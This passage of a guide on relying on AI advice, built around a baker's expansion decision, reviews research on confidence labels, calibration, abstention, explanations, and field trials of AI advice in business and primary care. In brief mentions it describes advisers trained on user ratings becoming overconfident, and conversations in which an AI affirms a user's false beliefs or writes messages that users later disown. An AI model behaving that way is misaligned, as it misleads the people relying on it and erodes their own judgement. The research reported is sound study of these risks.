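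She can decide about the second shop without settling on an exact weight, but the size of the expected gain matters. At a weight of 0.8, her estimate is 62% and the expected gain from opening is 22,000. At 0.3, her estimate is 42% and the expected gain is 2,000, so a small mistake about the rent could turn it into a loss. If she can't justify a weight much above 0.25, another month at the market stall would probably help her more than a long debate about how far to trust the adviser.

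## Presenting advice so that people can reject it when it is wrong

Even if the baker gives her adviser the right weight on average, she may still follow its advice when it is wrong. The way the adviser presents its answers can help her tell which ones to reject.

### Widening the gap

Suppose again that the adviser gets 80 out of 100 yes/no questions right. The baker follows 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so she ends up with 76 right answers (72 she accepts and 4 mistakes she corrects). The table compares two ways of changing this.

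| | Right advice she follows | Wrong advice she follows | Her right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90% | 80% | 76 |
| After a general warning about AI | 70% | 60% | 64 |
| With a display that exposes mistakes | 90% | 40% | 84 |

The warning lowers her rates of following right and wrong advice by the same amount, so she loses 16 right answers to avoid four wrong ones. The better display widens the gap between those rates, and she then gets more answers right than the adviser's 80. Like the warning, raising her trust in all the advice wouldn't widen the gap. It would help her with this adviser but hurt her with one that was usually wrong.

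*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered law-school reasoning questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that could be right or wrong. Some saw a reminder to verify the advice, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got the reasoning without the final answer. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

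The researchers divided the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. This ratio can be misleading. In the baker's example, the general warning raises it from 1.13 to 1.17 even though she gets 12 fewer answers right. Anyone comparing designs should therefore ask for both rates.

### Showing how sure the adviser is

If the adviser says how sure it is, the baker can spend her time checking the doubtful answers. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answers. The researchers had scripted the suggestions so that half were right.

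Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the confidence label matched the answer (high on a right answer or low on a wrong one), but by only 2 points when it didn't. People who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it if the right suggestion came with low confidence. The odds ratio of keeping it to correcting it was 5.96, where 1 would mean that both were equally common, compared with 0.53 when the suggestion came with high confidence.

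A real adviser can't match its labels to its answers this well. Even if it is calibrated, one in ten of the answers it labels 90% confident is wrong, and the user can't tell from the screen which ones are. The 20-point difference is therefore closer to an ideal than to what a buyer should expect. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles in a fixed order, so the puzzles may explain part of the difference.

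An AI's stated confidence helps people reject wrong advice when it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this metacognitive sensitivity and reports an experiment in which people made better decisions when the AI had more of it. Calibration alone doesn't provide it, because an adviser can be calibrated while giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy.

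An adviser that admits doubt is harder to sell. Fregosi and colleagues' participants rated highly confident advice 2.48 out of 4 for usefulness and unconfident advice 1.87. A developer who trains an adviser on such ratings may end up with one that sounds too sure.

### Why a calibrated figure can still mislead

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a perfectly calibrated confidence figure can still keep a sensible person from making the best decisions when she combines it with her own confidence.

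In a hypothetical group of 400 shop owners with the same gains and losses as the baker, half are keen on their plans and half are doubtful. The adviser gives each owner either 30% or 60%.

| | Adviser says 30% | Adviser says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful owners | 50 of 100 shops succeed | 30 of 100 shops succeed |
| Keen owners | 10 of 100 shops succeed | 90 of 100 shops succeed |

The adviser is calibrated, because 60 of the 200 shops it gives a 30% chance of success do succeed, as do 120 of the 200 it gives a 60% chance. The owners' feelings are informative too, since keen owners succeed more often than doubtful ones. But with a break-even point of 40%, doubtful owners should open when the adviser says 30% and stay out when it says 60%, which hardly anyone would do.

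This could happen if the doubtful owners at 30% had read the same outdated sales report as the adviser, while the keen owners at 60% knew about a competitor that the adviser had missed. The best possible decisions would bring an average gain of 15,000 per owner. If owners treat a higher figure as a reason to open, the average gain is at most 12,500, which they reach when only the keen owners open.

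Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore add a condition called human alignment. If the person and the AI are both at least as confident about one shop as about another, the first shop must be at least as likely to succeed. The AI doesn't have to agree with her. When the condition holds, she can make the best decisions using a rule in which more confidence never makes her less willing to open a shop. If it holds only approximately, the loss is at most proportional to the misalignment.

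A developer can meet the condition by calibrating the adviser separately for each level of the person's own confidence, a method called multicalibration. In the example, the adviser would first ask owners how confident they felt. Where it used to say 30%, it would now tell doubtful owners 50% and keen owners 10%. Where it used to say 60%, it would tell doubtful owners 30% and keen owners 90%. Every owner could then open if the figure was above 40%, and the average gain would be 15,000.

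This takes far more data than one baker can supply. With ten levels of AI confidence, five levels of human confidence and 50 past cases for each combination, the developer needs 2,500 cases. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that people report their own confidence imprecisely, which can affect the alignment.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested with 703 people whether an AI's advice is more useful when its confidence matches their own more closely. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's confidence and could guess again. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers varied which cards each group saw, which changed how closely the AI's confidence matched theirs.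 Among people whose first guess was poor, a closer match raised the share who ended with the best guess by at least 15 percentage points.

Those groups also had different information, so alignment may not explain the whole gain. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers kept the selection of cards the same and recalibrated the AI to participants' confidence. This roughly halved the largest misalignment but raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 points. The problem shown by the mathematics is real, but recalibration has so far helped only a little.

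### Declining to answer

An adviser can also stay silent when it is unsure. Suppose it is unsure about 20 of the baker's 100 questions and would get only half of those right, but gets 70 of the other 80 right. If it declines the 20, then 87.5% of the answers it gives are right. A baker who would otherwise have followed all its advice gains only if she gets more than ten of the 20 right on her own.

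Withholding some advice can also change how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. People made each choice before seeing the AI's response to it. One group always got advice. The other learned that the AI would advise selectively, and twice saw "No advice available". Both groups got advice on the last two decisions.

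| Share who switched to the AI's choice on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among everyone else could be due to chance. The rise among self-rated experts seems to come from preventing fatigue. When these experts had first made a poor choice, their acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session if the AI always advised, but went from 60.6% to 67.2% if it sometimes declined. The experts also reported less mental effort when it sometimes declined, though the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 points of the higher acceptance.

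All the advice in the experiment was sound, and the AI declined at random. Accepting more of the advice therefore did no harm, but the experiment can't show whether silence helps people reject wrong advice. An adviser that stays silent on the wrong questions could make self-rated experts more willing to accept its mistakes.

People who know little about a subject may also need help most when the adviser declines to give advice. "I can't estimate this without the rent" is more useful to the baker than "No advice available", because she can look up the rent.

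### Giving reasons

A reason can be easier to check than a conclusion. The baker can't see whether 70% is right, but if the adviser says that 900 people pass the shop each day, she can stand outside and count them.

But giving reasons can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) found that transparency about an AI's advice increased over-reliance and harmful changes of mind, but had no comparable effect on helpful ones. In Choi and colleagues' pension experiment, a short explanation made no clear difference to how far people followed the advice. Fregosi and colleagues describe the opposite danger, that an incoherent or irrelevant explanation puts people off correct advice.

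The adviser should therefore give the baker reasons she can check, with a source and date for each. A reason like "strong local demand" sounds convincing but gives her nothing to look up.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a screen that hides the AI's answer until an accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. This records the accountant's view before the AI can influence it. A further argument, from *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, is that people who see advice together with the question have less reason to think about the question, which can make over-reliance artificially high.

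The accounting proposal leaves open whether answering first reduces harmful reliance or makes people stick with a wrong initial answer. The puzzle, card and finance experiments can't settle the question, because all their participants answered first.

An AI can also lower a person's confidence in their first answer even after they have recorded it. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. After a short conversation, 440 people predicted how much money another player had given them and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI.

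The researchers set the estimate above or below whatever the participant had predicted, and no AI had analysed the conversation. Participants' confidence still fell, and it fell more among those who rejected the estimate. The study had no group without advice, so part of the drop may have come from being asked twice.

Confidence gave people some protection when it matched their accuracy. In that group, 48% of those who felt unsure moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those who felt sure. The difference was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The baker should write down her reasons as well as her number, so that she can check whether the adviser has answered them or merely disagreed.

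### Showing several options and the case against each

If the adviser just recommends opening the second shop, the baker can only accept or refuse. If it also lists the other options and the strongest objection to each, she can compare them and may notice that investing in her existing shop would earn more.

Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes an experiment in which University of Michigan researchers gave 482 US adults personal dilemmas, such as whether to forgive a cheating partner. After participants chose, a chatbot either supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made them more confident, but a challenge did not significantly lower their confidence. Participants it challenged were more likely to see the chatbot as machine-like and were less interested in using it for similar conversations.

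This differs from Soleimanof and Neufeld's result, possibly because a prediction about money can turn out to be wrong, while the dilemmas had no right answer. If so, objections about facts, such as "The lease makes you pay for roof repairs," will work better than objections such as "You may be taking on too much."

A list of options takes longer to read and can still omit the best one, so the baker should add any options of her own before she compares them.

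### Waiting until asked

An adviser that waits until the baker asks gives her time to think and lets her skip advice she doesn't need. In practice, people ask very often. Marcoccia and colleagues tested an AI that gave wrong answers about films. In one experiment people had to request its advice, and in another the advice appeared automatically. When money was at stake, people answered 16% of the questions correctly if they had to request advice and 14% if it appeared automatically. Such a small difference between separate experiments means little.

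An adviser that waits to be asked also fails people who don't realise they need help. Colombatto and colleagues note that people who feel confident in their knowledge may be less inclined to seek AI advice, even when the system is reliable. A baker who is sure she understands leases may never ask about hers. The adviser can hold back its opinions until she asks, but it should point out a serious error unprompted, such as installing the ovens before the electrical upgrade.

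### A screen for the baker

Kokje and colleagues (2026) studied AI advice on matching faces and concluded that no single presentation suits every use. The screen below is for one large decision that the baker has time to consider. The experiments did not test these features together, so a developer should measure how often people using the finished screen follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

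| Order | What the adviser shows | What the baker can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An empty box for her own estimate, how sure she is and why | How far the advice later moves her, and whether it answers her reasons |
| 2 | The facts it will use, such as the rent and the number of passers-by, with sources and dates | Whether any fact is wrong, old or missing |
| 3 | A 70% chance of success, her 40% break-even point, and its record (35 of 50 earlier forecasts at 70% came true) | Whether the figure is believable, and how large an error would change her decision |
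| 4 | The assumption that matters most: a 25% chance that a supermarket opens across the road, with a 40% chance of success if it does and 80% if it doesn't | Whether she knows more about the supermarket than the adviser does |
| 5 | Her options: open the second shop (expected gain 30,000, but a 30% chance of losing 40,000), invest in the existing shop (a certain 35,000, but no second site), or do nothing (no gain) | Whether another option suits her better |
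| 6 | What it can't estimate, such as trade in year eight, and why | Where she needs other help, or a lease that she can end early |
| 7 | A recommendation, if she asks for one | Whether it follows from the rest of the screen |

She gives her own estimate first because she can't give an independent one after seeing 70%. The facts come before the forecast so that she can correct them before the adviser uses them.

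Suppose she reaches the fourth item and knows the supermarket has already signed its lease. The chance of success is then 40%, her expected gain from the second shop is zero, and the guaranteed 35,000 from her existing shop is better. A screen that showed only "70%: open the shop" would have given her no reason to mention the supermarket.

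## Testing whether following the advice improves results

A clear screen may help the baker reject bad advice, but she also needs to know whether people who follow such advice end up better off. She can't learn this from high ratings, even those given by professional advisers.

Kumar and colleagues, whose raters preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5, also compared both models with human advice. They took 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and collected four replies to each: the top-voted comment, another popular comment, and one reply from each model. The 161 raters ranked the replies without knowing who wrote them, and put both models' replies clearly above the top-voted comment. The models' lead grew when the raters imagined someone following each reply for several months.

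Nobody in the study followed a reply, so the raters could only guess how well each would work, and their rankings aren't evidence that any reply would make someone more disciplined. The rankings also depended on how the researchers phrased the question. In a second test, the researchers had a language model edit the top-voted comments and GPT-4o's replies. Raters ranked the edited comments first overall, after editing had increased their average length from 113 to 317 words. But when asked to consider long-term benefit, raters ranked the edited GPT-4o replies first.

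### What a sound trial needs

Comparing people who use an adviser with people who don't can make a useless adviser look good. Suppose 60% of keen bakers and 40% of half-hearted ones succeed, whatever advice they get. If 80 of 100 keen bakers and 20 of 100 half-hearted ones use the adviser, 56% of users succeed and 44% of non-users do, a 12-point gap that the advice didn't cause. Assigning the adviser by coin toss would have given both groups about the same share of keen bakers.

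A fair trial should also compare the adviser with whatever people would otherwise use, since bakers without it might read a guide or ask an accountant. The comparison group should get some kind of help because any help may prompt owners to think harder about their business.

Finally, researchers have to measure the result that matters, after it has had time to appear. For a shop, this is profit some months later, not how confident the owner feels at the end of the chat.

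The baker can run a trial on how many loaves to bake each day, though not on a single lease. Each evening she writes down her own number for the next day, asks the adviser for its number, and tosses a coin to decide which to use. She then records the unsold loaves and the customers she had to turn away. After two months she can compare the days she used her own number with the days she used the adviser's. Because the coin chose between them, the weather and her mood should have affected both sets of days about equally.

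### Personal advice in the United Kingdom

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of personal advice by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK each talked to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most were randomly assigned to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest discussed their hobbies. About 95% answered further questions two to three weeks later.

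By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, which matches the high rates of deference in laboratory experiments. But the chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. Part of the 75.6% may therefore reflect a general willingness to try a suggestion, or to claim to have tried it.

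People were not much more careful when more was at stake. Among those who rated their problem as very serious, 62% said they had followed the advice. The researchers also used language models to grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each recommendation was, and found no clear link between these grades and whether people followed the recommendation.

The advice produced no lasting improvement in well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, life satisfaction and the like into one score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up the difference was −0.02, with a 95% range of −0.07 to 0.04, so a large benefit or harm to average well-being is unlikely. In each group, symptoms of depression or anxiety rose above a clinical threshold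 in about 6% to 8% of people.

People who followed advice about a personal problem improved by 0.11 more than those who didn't, but in the hobby group the gap was larger, at 0.17. Without the hobby group, a developer might have presented the 0.11 gap as proof that the advice worked. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to begin with, or may give more positive answers. A trial should therefore compare everyone who had access to the advice, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't have access.

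The trial can't show whether asking GPT-4o is better than asking nobody, because everyone talked to a chatbot. Well-being may also be the wrong measure for some advice. A person who rewrites her CV may be no happier three weeks later but still get a better job after that. The researchers relied on participants' own reports of what they had done. They also filtered out potentially harmful replies, which 22 of the 2,302 participants would otherwise have seen.

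Giving GPT-4o personal information about the participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Personalised advice also led to slightly higher well-being than unpersonalised advice, but no higher than in the hobby group.

Personalisation at first had a different effect in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 992 people discussed relationships with a language model once a day for five days. One group's model had no personal information, another's received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a questionnaire. After the first day's conversation, the second and third groups reported taking up less of the advice than the first. The researchers suggest that a model can put people off if it seems to have too much information about them. But the second group's model had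 no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so its instructions about personalising may have caused the difference.

Over the five days, every group took up more of the advice and rated the model as more competent and useful. The study didn't measure whether anyone's relationships improved, so growing satisfaction may reflect familiarity more than good advice. People in the first two groups also became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, while those whose model had a profile did not. The study had no group without AI, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. A trial should still record whom else people consult, because an AI that replaces a good accountant is only worth using if it is better than the accountant.

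### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) measured how AI advice affected business revenue and profits. Starting in May 2023, the researchers recruited 640 owners of small and medium businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms and fast-food shops. They surveyed the owners' revenue and profits three times before the trial. They randomly gave half the owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide, balancing the groups by gender and past performance. They surveyed the owners four more times over the next two months, and 97% completed all of these surveys.

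For each question, the adviser gave three to five practical suggestions and explained how to carry them out. The other group received a guide, which made the comparison fairer because both groups got help and so had similar reasons to report good results. However, owners rarely read such guides, so the trial probably came close to comparing the adviser with no help.

The researchers combined revenue and profits into one index. They expressed changes in the index in standard deviations, a unit based on how much results varied between businesses.

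| Owners | Effect of the AI adviser | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Below-median performance before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Above-median performance before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |

The average effect could easily be zero. But the weaker businesses' revenue or profits were nearly 10% lower with the adviser. The stronger businesses did about 15% better, although the range for them includes zero. The evidence that the two halves differed is therefore firmer than the evidence that the stronger half gained. The researchers had announced this comparison in advance, so they are less likely to have found the pattern by trying many ways of dividing the owners.

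The February 2024 version of the paper reported that weaker owners did worse because they had asked for help with harder tasks. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, attributes the difference to which suggestions the owners chose to carry out, rather than to their questions or the advice they received.

To see how that choice could matter, suppose the adviser suggests that a baker cut prices by 10% or offer a breakfast menu. A baker who sells a loaf for 4 and spends 3.40 making it earns 0.60 per loaf. After the price cut she earns 0.20, so she has to sell three times as many loaves to make the same profit. A baker who makes the loaf for 2.40 has to sell only a third more. If the baker with the thin margin picks the price cut because it is easy, she may lose money on a suggestion that would have worked for someone else.

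The two explanations call for different remedies. If hard questions caused the losses, the adviser could warn owners about them or decline to answer. If the owners' choices caused the losses, the adviser needs to ask about margins and cash before it suggests anything, and then help the owner choose. Both explanations are less certain than the main result, because the researchers randomised who got the adviser but not which questions people asked or which suggestions they tried.

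The trial lasted only two months after the owners got the adviser, so it could have missed gains from investments that cost money at first and paid off later. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. The researchers were comparing young Kenyan businesses with each other, so our baker can't assume she belongs in the stronger half just because her first shop makes a profit.

### Alerts for clinicians in Kenya

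Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, tested AI advice for trained staff. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year medical qualification. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends a patient's record to GPT-4o as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Clinicians don't need to ask a question to get advice, and they can always overrule the tool.

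*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the tool. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had it then looked for errors in a random sample of 5,666 visit records. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

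These are relative reductions. The paper's other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Even with the tool, the physicians found fault with the treatment in about half of the records.

Much of the gain may have depended on coaching. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as the other group would have. Penda then had respected colleagues demonstrate the tool, coached individual clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20%. The reduction in treatment errors rose from an uncertain 4% in the first month to 13%.

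OpenAI funded this study and helped to write it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the same tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, which again used GPT-4o and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

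| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan about 1.7 times as high |
| How patients did | 3.8% not feeling better with the tool, 4.3% without it (no clear difference) | Treatment failure in 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without it (no clear difference) |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and comparison with colleagues | No added incentives |

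The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Both found better records, and neither found a clear difference in how patients did.

The treatment failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, and a ratio below 1 favours the tool. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians, which matters because the two groups of patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others.

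When two groups have different mixes of patients, a tool that reduces failures can appear to increase them. Suppose that the tool cuts failures by a quarter at two clinics, from 4% to 3% at one with very ill patients and from 1% to 0.75% at the other. If 60% of the AI group but only 30% of the other group attend the first clinic, the overall failure rate is 2.1% with the tool and 1.9% without it. Something similar may have happened in the trial.

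The 95% range for the odds ratio was 0.55 to 1.08, so the results are consistent with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher odds of failure. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that this equals between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The trial therefore makes a large harm unlikely, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from no benefit.

Records can improve without a clear effect on patients. One reason is that most errors don't lead to treatment failure. Physicians in the 2025 study found treatment errors in about half of the records, but only about 2% of patients in the 2026 trial had a treatment failure. Many people with a cough recover even if they get the wrong medicine, and others stay ill after getting the right one. If treatment errors were the only cause of failure and each was equally likely to cause one, a 13% cut in errors would lower the failure rate from 2.0%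 to about 1.7%.

The trial was far too small to detect such a change. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. If we allow, as they did, for patients of the same clinician having similar results, a trial of this size had only about one chance in three of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. It would have needed about 32,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, and more than 100,000 for a fall to 1.7%.

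The records may also have improved more than the care. If an alert reminds a clinician to write down a patient's temperature, physicians who read the record will rate it more highly, even if the treatment is the same. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, which suggests that the tool changed some prescriptions too. Running the language model cost about $0.04 per patient.

Clinicians also often didn't fully follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the 2026 trial and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's decision on whether to follow the alert was justified in only 28.4% of cases. More coaching might have increased the benefit, but clinicians shouldn't follow every alert, because about 4% were inappropriate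 or unsafe.

The tool in the 2025 study cut treatment errors by 21.5% according to GPT-4.1's grading of the records, but by only 12.7% according to the physicians' grading. A clinic that relied on an AI grader could therefore overestimate how much its AI adviser helps.

### Members of the public judging medical scenarios

The University of Oxford announced a randomised trial with nearly 1,300 members of the public. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. They were asked to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. One group used a language model, and the other used whatever they normally would, such as an online search. The announcement doesn't name the models or give the dates of the trial.

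The models did well on standard tests of medical knowledge, but the people who used them made no better decisions than the other group. The researchers found that information was lost in three places:

- **Before the question.** People often didn't know which facts the model needed. Someone might mention the headache and the drinking but not that the pain came on within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding in the brain.
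- **In the answer.** Small changes in how people worded a question led to very different replies.
- **After the answer.** Replies often mixed good and bad advice, and people struggled to tell them apart.

Errors at each step of a conversation compound. Suppose a model gives the right advice 95% of the time when it has all the important facts. If people supply those facts 70% of the time and pick out the right advice 80% of the time, they will make the right decision by following its advice only about 53% of the time (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.8). A perfect model would raise this only to 56%, but a model that asked the right questions might raise the 70% to 90%, and the total to 68%. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer should test the whole conversation as well as the model's knowledge.

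Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, warned that chatbots can give wrong advice and that asking one about symptoms can be dangerous. The trial supports the first claim. On the second, the university reported only that people who used a model made no better decisions than the others, which leaves open whether they made worse ones. The participants also judged someone else's symptoms from a written description. People with a real headache may notice and report different things, and have more reason to be careful.

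### Who chose what to act on

In all these trials a person made the final choice, but some people had to do much more than others before they could use the advice.

| Trial | AI model and date | What people had to do | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o, May 2024 version | Describe a personal problem and choose which suggestions to try | No lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies |
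| Otis and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | Think of business questions and choose among several suggestions | No clear average effect, and weaker businesses did worse |
| Korom and colleagues; Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2025 | Respond to an alert about a patient's record | Better records, but no clear change in how patients did |
| University of Oxford | Not named | Decide what to tell the model and which advice to believe | No better decisions than with usual sources |

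The clinicians had the easiest task because they didn't have to know what to ask, each alert concerned one record, and their training helped them judge the alert. The business owners and the people judging medical scenarios had to ask the right question and then pick the right part of the answer, often with little training in the subject.

This may help explain why the clearest improvement came from the clinics, but four cases are too few to be sure. The trials also differed in subject and in what the researchers measured. Advice affects error rates in a record much more directly than it affects profits or well-being, so error rates are easier to change. When researchers measured how patients did, the clinics' results were unclear too. The best evidence that choice matters comes from within the Kenyan business trial, where owners appear to have received similar advice and used it differently.

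The baker should therefore get help choosing among ideas as well as coming up with them. If the adviser gives her five suggestions, she can ask which would lose money at her margins, which she can try for a week, and what result should make her stop.

### Old trials and new models

The models named in these trials, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are now several generations old, partly because trials take a long time to run and publish. The last patient joined the 2026 Penda trial in July 2025, and the paper appeared almost a year later. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time, and expect newer versions to reason better and have better safeguards.

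Better models should make fewer mistakes, and they may be better at asking for missing facts. These improvements could help most in cases like the Oxford trial, where people didn't know what to tell the model. They would do less for a business owner who receives five sensible suggestions and picks the one that doesn't suit her shop. Better models could also make people less careful, and then the remaining mistakes would do more harm.

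The old results are therefore a poor guide to how accurate today's advisers are. They are more useful for showing how a good answer can fail to produce a good result. An organisation that wants to know whether a current model helps its own staff or customers will probably need to run its own trial.

### A trial that a firm or clinic could copy

Suppose a chain with 200 bakeries wants to know whether an AI adviser improves its managers' decisions. It could proceed like this:

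1. **Choose one main result and a date.** For example, the trial will compare each shop's average monthly profit over the six months after the managers get the adviser. Write this down before the trial starts, along with any groups to compare separately, such as weaker and stronger shops.
2. **Measure the starting point.** Record each shop's profit for at least three months beforehand.
3. **Pair similar shops and toss a coin.** Put shops with similar profits in the same region together, and give the adviser to one of each pair. This avoids groups as uneven as those in the Penda trial. Assign whole shops, because managers who work together will share advice.
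4. **Give the other shops a fair alternative.** They should keep the help they already have, and get as many reminders and as much coaching as the shops with the adviser.
5. **Record every step.** Keep what the manager asked, what the adviser said, what the manager did and why. If profits don't change, these records may show whether the advice was bad, the managers ignored it, or they chose the wrong parts.
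6. **Have someone else measure the result.** The person who calculates the profits should not know which shops had the adviser.
7. **Count every shop in its original group.** Include shops whose managers never opened the adviser. Report the range of plausible effects as well as the average.
8. **Set a limit for harm.** Decide in advance what loss, or what kind of accident, would stop the trial.
9. **Fix the model version.** If the developer replaces the model halfway through, analyse the two periods separately. Run a smaller trial after any later change.

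The chain should also check that it has enough shops. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a common rule of thumb is:

shops per group = 16 × (standard deviation of profit / difference to detect)²

If monthly profits have a standard deviation of 2,000 and the chain wants to detect a difference of 500, it needs 256 shops per group, but it has only 200 in total. If profits before and during the trial have a correlation of 0.8, measuring them beforehand reduces the number needed by a factor of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, to about 93 per group. The chain could then run the trial with 186 shops.

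A clinic can follow the same steps by assigning clinicians instead of shops, separately within each site. It will need more patients than it would calculate from a formula that treats their results as independent, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The Penda researchers allowed for one and a half times as many. A clinic that can't recruit tens of thousands of patients should choose a result that is more common than treatment failure but still matters to patients, such as the number of days before they can return to work or school.

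## Keeping goals, skills and responsibility with people

Even if profits rise during the chain's trial, the managers may stop asking what they want from their shops or forget how to set prices without help. A single mistake by the adviser could now affect all 200 shops, and the chain may not have settled who would pay for it. These problems can arise even when most of the advice is good.

### Handing over judgement

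The baker wants a second shop so that she can pay a manager and see more of her children. If every conversation with her adviser is about expected gain, she may end up choosing sites by profit alone and pursuing a goal she never chose, even if each answer is correct.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for people handing over judgement in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They defined three ways in which a conversation could lead someone away from the facts or from their own values:

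| Category | What it could look like for the baker | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion: the user may come to believe something false | The adviser agrees that her landlord is plotting against her | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion: the user lets the AI decide what is right | She asks whether opening a shop makes her a bad mother, and accepts the verdict | None found |
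| Action distortion: the user hands over actions that should express her values | She sends an old employee a dismissal letter exactly as the adviser wrote it | 0.018% |

The potential for harm was more common than signs of actual harm. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". Anthropic defines a case as severe when the AI's role is so extensive that it fundamentally compromises the person's own judgement. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. Severe potential in the other two categories was rarer.

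About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% of those on software development. People usually asked for the verdict or the script themselves. They gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, although ratings were well below average where people had already acted against their values. Some people who had sent messages Claude wrote said afterwards that "it wasn't me".

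The rates are rough. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If it wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The rates could also be too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and missed anyone who regretted the advice but never came back to say so. The results cover only Claude. Conversations with at least moderate potential became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people giving feedback had changed.

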